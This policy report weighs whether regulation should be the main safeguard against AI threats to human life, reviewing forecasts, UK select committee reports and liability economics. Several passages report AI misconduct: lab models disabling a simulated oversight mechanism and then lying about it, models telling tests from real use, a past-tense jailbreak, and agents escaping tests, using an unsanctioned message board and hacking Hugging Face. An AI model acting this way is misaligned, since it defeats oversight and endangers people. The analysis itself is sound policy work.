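# Whether AI regulation should be the main safeguard against threats to human life

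## The question, the dangers and the possible safeguards

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of binding rules that a legislature sets in law and a public body enforces. Since 2023 parliaments have been asking whether such rules should be the main safeguard against AI systems that could kill people. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) raised the question in one sentence, the last of its twelve "challenges". It says that some people think AI is "a major threat to human life", and that "if that is a possibility, governance needs to provide protections for national security". A select committee such as this one is a group of members of Parliament that takes evidence and makes recommendations, which the government must answer but need not accept.

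The MPs inferred a duty to act from a mere possibility, without estimating how likely it was. They also narrowed their concern from human life to national security, which leaves out dangers such as a chatbot giving a sick person the wrong dose. They were hardly alarmist, having warned earlier in the same document against viewing AI as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions".

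In this report, a safeguard is anything that lowers the chance that an AI system causes deaths, or the number of deaths if it does. Which safeguard matters most depends on how the deaths would happen.

### Accidents, misuse, war and loss of control

The most obvious danger is a faulty product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, describes systems that invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice. Systems that score well on tests can still have these faults. In one study the report cites, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. The evidence on mental health is weaker. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's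 weekly users, some 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania, but the report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause such crises. Deaths from faulty products would mostly occur one or a few at a time, so a regulator could learn from the early ones.

Misuse is harm done by a person using an AI system as a tool. The most serious case is using AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because the developers' tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. It remains hard to judge how much physical obstacles, such as getting the materials, still hinder a novice. Cyberattacks can kill less directly, by shutting down a hospital or a power grid. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill useful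 to both defenders and attackers.

Military use fits neither description, because the state intends to kill. Lord Hunt, opening a House of Lords debate in January 2026, feared that autonomous weapons would make war more destructive and that armed forces could lose control of systems that contain AI. Two researchers had earlier told the Commons committee that AI might cause unintended escalation or weaken nuclear deterrence. Regulating military AI poses a particular difficulty, because the government that would write the rules also buys the systems.

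Loss of control means harm from an AI system that pursues ends its operators did not intend and that they cannot stop. Bengio and colleagues argue that the severe versions would require a system with abilities that could defeat oversight and a tendency to use them that way, and that someone would have to give it enough access to do damage. Some of this behaviour has appeared in laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. On evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause a real loss of control, partly because they lost track of long tasks. That limitation is easing. The length of task that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*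 (2026), described further leaps in autonomy by September 2026.

In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) how likely AI is to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while members of the public put it at 35%. Forecasters most often expected the first such event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military systems. They thought deliberate weaponisation by individuals or groups was less likely to be the cause, as were transport accidents. A cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it caused $100 billion in damage.

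### Why the makers cannot vouch for their models

The fear of mass death centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI systems each did one job. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Engineers build such a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage, the model's task is typically to predict the next word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. Developers then train the model further to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests. Because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line, as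 in a payroll program, the developers end up with a set of numbers that works but no list of rules that anyone could read.

This makes behaviour hard to predict. The score that training maximises only partly matches what the developers want, and a model can earn the same score by learning something else. In a small example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Until then, nobody could have told from watching the agent whether it had learned to get the coin or to go to that spot.

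Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output, because a model spreads information across a great many of its weights. They therefore have to rely on testing, which can miss dangerous behaviour. Users have got round safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, and models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet offer one for AI. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will carry the load a law requires, but there is no equivalent calculation for a law that requires a model never to help a poisoner.

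### How far the experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues give no figure for the chance of catastrophe. They synthesised published research and submitted drafts to reviewers, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They report that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others consider it implausible, either because they expect AI systems never to acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

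Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of making AI systems pursue the ends their makers intend, at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He also said the danger did not come from present models, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. His figure is one well-placed person's judgement, not a company forecast or a measurement, as The Next Web pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling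 with our lives*. Among AI lab staff, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances before 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

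| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hubinger's estimate is far higher than even the figure in the bottom row. He gives a higher chance that everyone will die within ten years than the median expert gives that a tenth of humanity will die by 2050. Some forecasters on the panel expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before the worst could happen. To that extent, a low figure from the panel already reflects expected regulation, so it cannot show that regulation is unnecessary.

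Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined why some experts are sceptical of these risks, writing to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and getting 111 replies. Of these, 42% agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people could always turn a misbehaving AI off. The answers tended to cluster into two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried respondents knew the least about safety research, but this may not explain their lack of worry, since people seldom read up on a field they think is mistaken.

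The argument that the danger is far off has held up worst, given the pace of the past year. The argument that people could switch a dangerous system off fails for open-weight models, because their developers have published the weights for others to run and cannot recall the copies. Whether advanced AI will have goals of its own is harder to resolve, and no survey will settle it. But even if the sceptics are right that it won't, their answer covers only loss of control, since people could still misuse AI or use it in war if it were only a tool.

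Other sceptics object to the priority given to extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. Asked for the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts, which ran a survey of that kind with 2,778 researchers in 2023, replied in its *FAQ* that the rival survey's response rate was 4%, against 15% for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that figure includes every questionnaire that was started. The two surveys are compatible in any case, because a researcher can give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry most about the misinformation already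 in circulation.

A legislator may not need an exact figure to justify some precaution. The median expert gave a 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2050 under slow progress. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the expected toll is eight million deaths, more than enough to justify some precaution. One objection is that a guess multiplied by a huge number is still a guess. Another is that attention is limited. Joelle Pineau, then vice-president of AI research at Meta, complained in 2023 that talk of human-level AI "takes the oxygen out of the room" for other discussions. Both objections bear on how much a country should spend on extinction risk in particular, but neither is a reason to ignore faulty medical software or weapons misuse.

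### The possible safeguards

The candidates differ in who acts, and when.

- Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm already done, which injured people enforce through the courts.
- Disclosure and pre-release testing rules make developers reveal what they know about a model's dangers and have it examined before the public can use it, sometimes only above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation.
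- Powers to approve, halt or prohibit let a public authority keep a dangerous system from being built or released, or order its withdrawal.
- Sector rules govern AI at the point of use, for instance in a hospital, a car or a weapon.
- Company safety policies are developers' own published rules on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them.
- Public defences, such as patching software, screening DNA orders and watching for outbreaks of disease, make an attack or accident less deadly whoever built the model.
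- Treaties commit states to common limits, so that a developer cannot escape them by moving abroad.

Safety rules and liability both rely on law, but they take effect at different times. A legislature sets a safety rule in advance, an agency checks whether companies comply, and a company that does not may face a penalty even if nobody has been hurt. A liability case normally starts only after somebody is hurt. The victim or the family then sues, and to win money they usually have to show that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. Liability protects everyone else only to the extent that other companies take care to avoid having to pay as well.

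Lawsuits can work well when the harm is traceable and the defendant can pay. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether harm from AI can be traced, because model developers, application builders, deployers and users all contribute to the outcome. No company could compensate for millions of deaths, and extinction would leave nobody to sue. Rules made in advance do not depend on compensation, but whoever drafts them has to know what to require of a technology that its own makers cannot fully predict.

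### Three meanings of "main"

People who agree on everything above could still disagree about whether regulation should be the main safeguard, because "main safeguard" has three senses. It can mean the safeguard that gets the most effort, the one whose removal would increase the danger most, or the one that makes the others compulsory. In a block of flats, a different fire safeguard may fit each sense. Most of the money may go into fire-resistant walls and doors, while removing the smoke alarms might cause the most deaths. The building code makes both compulsory, and without it a builder could leave them out to save money.

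Regulation is not the main safeguard against dangerous AI today if the main safeguard is the one that receives the most effort. Bengio and colleagues describe AI risk management as still largely voluntary. They report that twelve companies published or updated safety policies in 2025, while only a few jurisdictions were turning such practices into legal duties. If the main safeguard is instead the one whose removal would increase the danger most, the answer depends on the danger in question and on what companies would keep doing without the law. Strict rules for medical software, for example, could prevent many accidents but do nothing to stop a terrorist who runs an open-weight model at home.

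In the third sense, regulation has an advantage almost by definition, because an insurer or a big customer can press a reluctant company but only the law can oblige all of them. It still has to be shown that this compulsion would be worth having. It plausibly is when a careful company loses business to a careless one, a pressure that Bengio and colleagues describe among AI developers, because a common rule binds both. It is worth much less when models can recognise the test a rule requires and behave differently during it.

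## What parliamentary inquiries have concluded

Since 2023, British select committees have published five reports relevant to AI's danger to human life. The earliest recommended a short bill requiring existing regulators to consider a set of principles. The two from 2026 recommended giving public authorities the power to stop dangerous systems. Much of that shift came from a growing realisation that a British public body could examine a leading model before its release only if the developer agreed.

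### How an inquiry works

A committee usually opens an inquiry with a call for evidence, publishing its questions and inviting anyone to reply in writing. Members then question chosen witnesses in public and agree the text of a report, which the government has two months to answer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took fourteen months from launching its inquiry to publishing *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its six MPs and six peers included Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. They could require documents and examine witnesses, but they depended on other people to tell them what AI models can do.

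The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worked much faster in the autumn of 2026. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs began on 13 October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why safety concerns had led them to leave. Current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had to answer those accusations the same day. MPs heard last from officials and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks later. But it had decided against a general call for written evidence at the start, so anyone who doubted the inquiry's premise had little time to argue against it.

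The remaining two reports, both from 2024, are the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The second concluded the inquiry that had identified the twelve challenges the year before.

| Committee and date | Evidence heard | Danger to life | Main remedy |
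|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, August 2023 | 24 witnesses, over 100 written submissions | A possibility that governance must provide for | A narrow bill, at least obliging regulators to heed the government's principles |
| Communications and Digital Committee, February 2024 | 41 witnesses, over 900 pages of written evidence | Catastrophe unlikely within three years but possible; fear of extinction exaggerated | Compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models |
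| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, May 2024 | 33 witnesses over the whole inquiry | Extinction perhaps not an immediate concern, but not one to ignore | Readiness to legislate if existing powers fall short |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Ten hearings, over 70 written submissions | Very powerful systems could do widespread harm and escape control | An AI bill with bans, prior approval and a single regulator |
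| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Hearings with former AI company staff, four developers, officials and academics | Frontier AI is advancing faster than people can manage its risks | Laws to close ten gaps, and a duty on developers to prevent harm |

All five committees took evidence from people with something to gain. In 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that firms already in a strong position sometimes welcome regulation because it holds back newcomers, though it thought it irresponsible to ignore AI leaders who asked for rules. The Lords saw a "real and growing" risk that vested interests would capture the regulators. Government and industry roles still overlap. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI, the Commons committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, complained of a clear conflict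 of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic.

### The black box

Seven of the twelve challenges concern bias, privacy, faked images and voices, access to data, access to computing power, copyright and jobs. The other five concern threats to human life, and later committees have examined all five again.

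The MPs used the term "black box" challenge to mean that nobody can explain why some models produce a particular result. Their witnesses disagreed about how much this matters. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, called it "a counsel of despair" to assume that future systems must be opaque, and wanted society to demand more explicable ones. Andrew Hopkins, whose company Exscientia uses AI to design drugs, said that the company's tools were not inherently black boxes and that it was vital to connect a prediction with the data behind it. A group of Birmingham researchers and doctors argued that explainability should not be an absolute requirement if a tool has proved safe and effective, since other parts of medicine are fairly opaque too.

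In its final report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took a position close to the Birmingham group's. It advised policymakers to accept that some models will remain unexplainable and to check their outputs instead. Checking outputs works well enough for software that reads cancer scans, because a hospital can compare thousands of readings with what surgeons and pathologists later find. But it is much less reassuring when the worry is a rare and disastrous act, because testers may never see one.

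The MPs also had little confidence in the "human in the loop", a person who checks the machine's decisions, because that person may be unable to oversee a powerful and complex model effectively. The Joint Committee on Human Rights came to a similar view two years later. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of its findings, it insisted that a human's mere presence does not amount to meaningful involvement in an automated decision.

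If nobody can read an AI model's reasoning and human oversight is weak, safety depends heavily on who tests the model. The committees of 2023 and 2024 mostly discussed what to test. By November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was objecting that no independent body was required to verify developers' safety claims, and that developers could release a model without first providing evidence that it was safe.

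### Models that nobody can recall

The 2023 inquiry treated openness largely as a question about market power. Creative Commons, a non-profit that promotes sharing, told the MPs that the ability to build AI should not belong to a few. Mihaela van der Schaar, a Cambridge professor who works on AI in medicine, favoured open platforms where software handles sensitive patient data, so that outsiders could inspect the software and test it thoroughly. The committee also quoted an opposing view from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. He had told a journalist that models would one day make it quite easy to do a great deal of harm, so it made sense not to disclose how they work.

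These people were partly talking about different things. Openness lets people inspect a hospital's diagnostic software, which is a benefit whatever one thinks about publishing a model that could help someone make a weapon. The final report did little to separate the two issues. The MPs decided that the question should be whether the market was diverse and competitive enough, not whether models should be "open" or "closed". A competitive market may well lower prices and reduce dependence on a few American firms, but it also increases the number of developers who might publish a dangerous model's weights, and it does nothing to retrieve them once they are published.

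The Lords had seen this more clearly three months earlier. They acknowledged that open models widen access, but worried about dangerous capabilities spreading beyond anyone's control and asked the government to review the security implications quickly. In 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified "irreversible release" as a separate gap. It noted that Chinese developers were producing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. The committees have moved steadily towards treating publication of the weights as a safety decision.

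### Who answers for the harm

Witnesses in 2023 broadly agreed that everyone from a model's developer to its users should share responsibility. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, wanted obligations on developers, providers and end users. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) proposed dividing responsibility according to which part of the chain was most likely to lead to harm and what each company could practically do about it. This did not settle how much responsibility each should bear, and the final report added only that liability was not a matter for the courts alone.

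The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that responsibility for AI is shared unevenly in practice. British laws that might apply to AI do so mainly at the point of deployment, so they fall more on the organisation that uses a system than on the one that designed it. The committee also found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers, who are often weaker, have fewer resources and are less able to spot a danger. If a clinic uses a chatbot built on another company's model and the chatbot advises a fatal dose, the clinic may have had no means of discovering the fault, while the developer could have found it in testing and corrected it for every customer at once.

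The committee recommended placing responsibility with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which is similar to what DeepMind had proposed. But the committee wanted a legal duty of due diligence at every stage of the chain, heavier where an organisation's role is larger or the risk more serious. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee saw the European Union's AI Act as a useful starting point for defining those duties.

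### Catastrophe and extinction

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took oral evidence from 24 people in its 2023 inquiry, but quoted only two of them when discussing the existential challenge. Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, believed that predictions of extinction could come true, although he had also told the MPs that the models of the day were "very far from human-level intelligence". His co-researcher Michael Cohen assumed the danger was real and spoke about how states might respond to it.

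The MPs took the sceptical case from the press. They repeated Joelle Pineau's complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from other discussions, and a remark by Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at MIT Technology Review: "if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is". They also noted that the government's AI policy white paper rated existential risk as "high impact but low probability". The report records the disagreement but does not examine it, and neither side had to answer the other.

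A nearer danger seems to have concerned the chair, Greg Clark. In June 2023 Clifford, then advising the government, said that the models he expected within two years could "kill many humans, not all humans". Clark told PoliticsHome that ministers cannot put the matter off as a long-term worry when the government's own adviser gives such a warning. Clifford was forecasting what models would make possible, and although no such mass killing had happened by mid-2025, developers' own doubts that year about biological and chemical weapons partly support his forecast.

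The Lords distinguished catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and tens of billions in financial damage, from a threat to human life across the globe. They judged catastrophe unlikely within three years but would not rule it out. They said fears of extinction were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". They thought the government's focus had already shifted too far towards a narrow idea of AI safety, and they wanted faster action on cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, where AI was making existing crimes easier and cheaper.

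Defining catastrophe was an advance, because officials can plan for a disaster of a given size. The Lords' forecast has also held up. It covers the three years to February 2027, and nothing on that scale has happened. Their dismissal of extinction is less well founded, because they set out to study only those three years and most people who fear extinction expect it later. Three years without a catastrophe is therefore little evidence that those people are wrong.

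The Lords also found that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk, which they called an "intelligence blind spot" that required immediate attention. Nearly three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds at the top of its list of gaps. Without such thresholds, a government that finds a worrying ability in a model has no agreed point at which it must act.

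In May 2024 the MPs settled on a compromise. They thought existential risk might not be an immediate concern, but that nobody should ignore it and policy should focus mainly on present issues. Almost anyone could accept that wording, and it gave the next government no specific action to take.

The human rights committee went much further, which is surprising given its subject. Its findings concentrate on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, with examples such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. But it also held a hearing with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written a book on superintelligence, which opened with Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would redesign itself and supersede humans, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript. The committee recommended a ban on developing or providing very powerful systems that risk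 widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control. It named artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples, Rijo reports.

Such a ban is hard to apply to development, because an authority would have to judge what a model will be able to do before the developer has finished making it. It is also in tension with the 2023 report, which was "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable" when others proposed halting certain kinds of AI. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because the pause proposed in 2023 was meant to give governments time to catch up, whereas the human rights committee wanted a permanent ban on a class of systems it considered too dangerous to build. Still, anyone who doubts that governments could enforce a temporary halt has at least as much reason to doubt that they could enforce a permanent one.

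By the autumn of 2026, MPs were discussing incidents as well as forecasts. In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah described how several OpenAI agents had escaped a test in July, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. She asked the minister whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also referred to agents that had broken out of test environments and reached government systems. It cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. The incidents weaken the 2023 report's assurance that AI is like other technologies, in that humans instruct a tool and use what it produces, though they do not show that extinction is likely.

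### Whether other countries have to agree

Cohen used a thought experiment to argue for international rules at the 2023 inquiry. He described a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would actually kill everyone, including those who had hoped to benefit. If every government understood this, he argued, they would not race to reach it. Osborne thought the international framework for nuclear weapons offered a template.

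The argument depends on governments sharing an understanding of what advanced AI would do. A government that thinks the technology would probably work as intended has a strong reason to build it before its rivals, and experts are far from agreeing on what it would do. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recognised that it would be a major diplomatic and technical challenge to reach a common view and set up a system of inspection comparable to those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, told MPs that an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency was a long way off.

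The science committee called the governance of AI an international undertaking in 2023, but in 2024 it concluded that a global regime might be neither realistic nor desirable, although cooperation had economic and security benefits. The committees of 2026 have been more supportive of international rules. The human rights committee wanted a British AI bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the United Kingdom has signed but not ratified. At its last hearing, in February 2026, technology executives told members that international regulation was essential for the safety of advanced AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The business committee is now gathering evidence on a global safety convention, which it hopes Britain can secure during its presidency of the G20 group of large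 economies in 2027.

### From heeding principles to halting a release

In 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the coming session of Parliament. The government's white paper had set out five principles, including safety and accountability, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. Ministers had said they might later require regulators to have "due regard" to those principles, and the committee argued that this commitment alone justified a bill. Because a general election was approaching, the committee thought a new law was otherwise unlikely before late 2025.

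The committee wanted a bill quickly mainly to protect Britain's standing. It feared that European or American rules would become the international default, and said a bill would help the Prime Minister's ambition to lead on AI governance. It also compared AI with social media, which had been growing for twenty years while Parliament was still debating a safety law, and with human embryology, where it thought regulation had worked better. But a duty on existing regulators to consider some principles would not by itself have given anyone the right to inspect a frontier model or keep one off the market.

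In its final report, published in May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee no longer asked for a bill straight away. It said the next government should be ready to introduce one if regulators' existing powers and companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. Yet the report also contained evidence that the voluntary commitments were already failing. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers had agreed to let the testing institute examine models before release. According to Computer Weekly, Politico had since reported that the institute could not get access to some of them. The MPs called this "a major concern" if accurate.

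The MPs proposed that the government should name any developer that had refused the institute access to a model and publish its reason, according to UKAuthority. Publicity might embarrass a company that sells to cautious customers, but it would not get the institute a model that the company was determined to withhold. The MPs also worried about the ordinary regulators, and thought the £10 million set aside to help them deal with AI was clearly too little compared with the companies' resources.

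The Lords had faced much the same situation in February and drawn a firmer conclusion. They said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve", and asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models. Without such tests, they argued, the government could not respond if a dangerous ability emerged suddenly. They also warned against legislating too soon, citing the Red Flag Act of 1865, which made someone walk ahead of each motor vehicle with a red flag. But they pointed out that drivers did not have to wear seat belts until 1983, almost a century after their invention.

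In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights confirmed that the legal position had not improved. Regulators had no power to test AI systems before release or to block those that posed an unacceptable risk, and developers worked with AISI voluntarily. The committee proposed a dedicated AI bill that would sort systems by risk. Simple uses, such as shopping or planning a social event, would carry light duties, while high-risk systems would need approval in advance. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice and punish breaches. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for the government's reply has passed with no commitments.

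Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee broke the problem down into ten gaps in British safeguards:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The law gives public testers no right of access to models.
3. No independent body has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. There are too few controls on how developers train and contain models, and use them internally, before release.
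5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They need not report incidents.
7. No authority has adequate power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for a release that nobody can reverse.
9. People who suffer harm lack adequate routes to liability and redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Several of these repeat earlier findings. The Lords had wanted compulsory tests, and the human rights committee had objected to the lack of any power to test a system or stop its release. The fourth gap is the most important addition, because nearly all earlier proposals took effect when a company released a model or a customer used it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before a rule triggered by release would have applied. The tenth gap matters because, if the danger arises inside a company, employees may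 be the only people able to report it. Former employees were the first witnesses this committee called.

The committee proposed combining targeted rules for known risks with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and international cooperation. It did not expect one kind of law to close all ten. Targeted rules cover only dangers that legislators have thought of. A general duty to prevent harm also covers unforeseen dangers, but leaves companies unsure how to comply. Criminal penalties may deter someone planning an attack, but will not affect a model that has escaped its operators' control. The MPs also conceded that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, recounts that when the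 Prime Minister set out principles for AI safety on 30 November, the committee's chair claimed that many of them came from the report.

### Australia's emphasis on uses

An Australian inquiry reached a different conclusion about where the law should apply. The Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024, which took submissions and held six public hearings before reporting that November. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, the committee recommended legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI. It also recommended more financial and other support for developing Australian AI, protection for workers' rights, and measures to manage the environmental impact of AI infrastructure.

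The Australians agreed with the British committees of 2026 that voluntary good conduct was not enough. But their inquiry was about adopting AI, and they tied legal duties to the risk of each particular use. This approach suits a country that mostly buys its AI from abroad, because Australia can easily enforce its law against hospitals and employers on its own soil. It fits less well with what happened at Hugging Face, where agents under test caused the harm before any customer had used them.

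## Safety rules compared with liability after harm

A company that releases a dangerous AI model earns the revenue, but most of the people the model might kill have no connection to the company. Unless the company expects to pay for their deaths, it has a financial reason to spend too little on preventing them. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Safety rules address this problem by requiring precautions. Liability addresses it by making the company pay for the harm it causes. A company that expected to be liable for all the harm would choose every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented.

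In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between the two methods depends on four factors: whether regulators or private parties know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay in full, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that the law was broadly right to leave everyday accidents mainly to liability and to also regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

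### Four tests applied to frontier AI

Liability lets the company that trains a model choose the precautions, which makes sense because the company knows far more about the model than an official does. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan agrees that expertise is extraordinarily concentrated in the leading developers. But he argues that the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason not to look for dangers. A company that investigates a risk creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use to show it knew about the risk. The company may then have to pay punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. The same pattern appears in cases about toxic chemicals. The developers' advantage in knowledge is therefore smaller than it looks, and they know no more than anyone else about some dangers.

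Safety rules have an advantage over liability when a disaster would cost more than the company responsible owns, because the company would lose nothing extra if the disaster were even worse. Insurance currently does little to change this. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

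Another argument for safety rules is that developers may escape lawsuits. If criminals use an open-weight model in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model it was. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs of what users did. Ramakrishnan points out that releasing the weights is therefore not only riskier but also leaves less evidence. Victims who do identify the model may still have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, for instance by showing that more testing would have revealed the fault. American courts have sometimes relaxed such requirements, most importantly for people with cancer caused by asbestos. CSIS notes that British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so an injured person generally has to prove negligence in an industry that has no settled standard of care.

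Liability usually costs less to administer than safety rules, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas inspectors also spend time on firms that would never have harmed anyone. The saving is small for frontier AI, which has only a few developers to inspect. A draft bill in the US Congress would fund the body that licenses their auditors at $100 million a year, which is little compared with the damage at stake.

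### A precaution worth £1 billion

Suppose a developer has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost £1 trillion. A precaution costing £100 million a year would cut the chance to 0.1%. This would reduce society's expected loss by £1 billion a year, ten times what the precaution costs.

The developer sees much less of that benefit. If it has £10 billion to lose, bankruptcy limits its loss to £10 billion, and the same reduction in risk is worth only £10 million to it. By taking the precaution it would make itself £90 million a year worse off. In general, a company that looks only at its own money will take a precaution when

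*q* × *d* × *W* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that victims would sue successfully, *d* is the cut in the yearly chance of disaster, *W* is what the company has to lose (up to the full cost of the disaster) and *c* is the yearly cost of the precaution. Even if victims were certain to win, the developer would need £100 billion at stake to break even. If their chance were one in two, it would need £200 billion. Google's parent company has that much to lose, but a start-up does not, so liability disciplines the richest developers best.

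A rule requiring the precaution would bring society a net gain of £900 million a year if the regulator has judged the precaution correctly. If the regulator is too optimistic and the precaution cuts the risk by only 0.005 percentage points, it would be worth £50 million a year, which is £50 million less than it costs. The precaution breaks even at a cut of 0.01 points, so the regulator could overestimate its effect tenfold without causing a net loss. Wrongly dismissing the precaution as useless would be a more expensive mistake, costing society £900 million a year.

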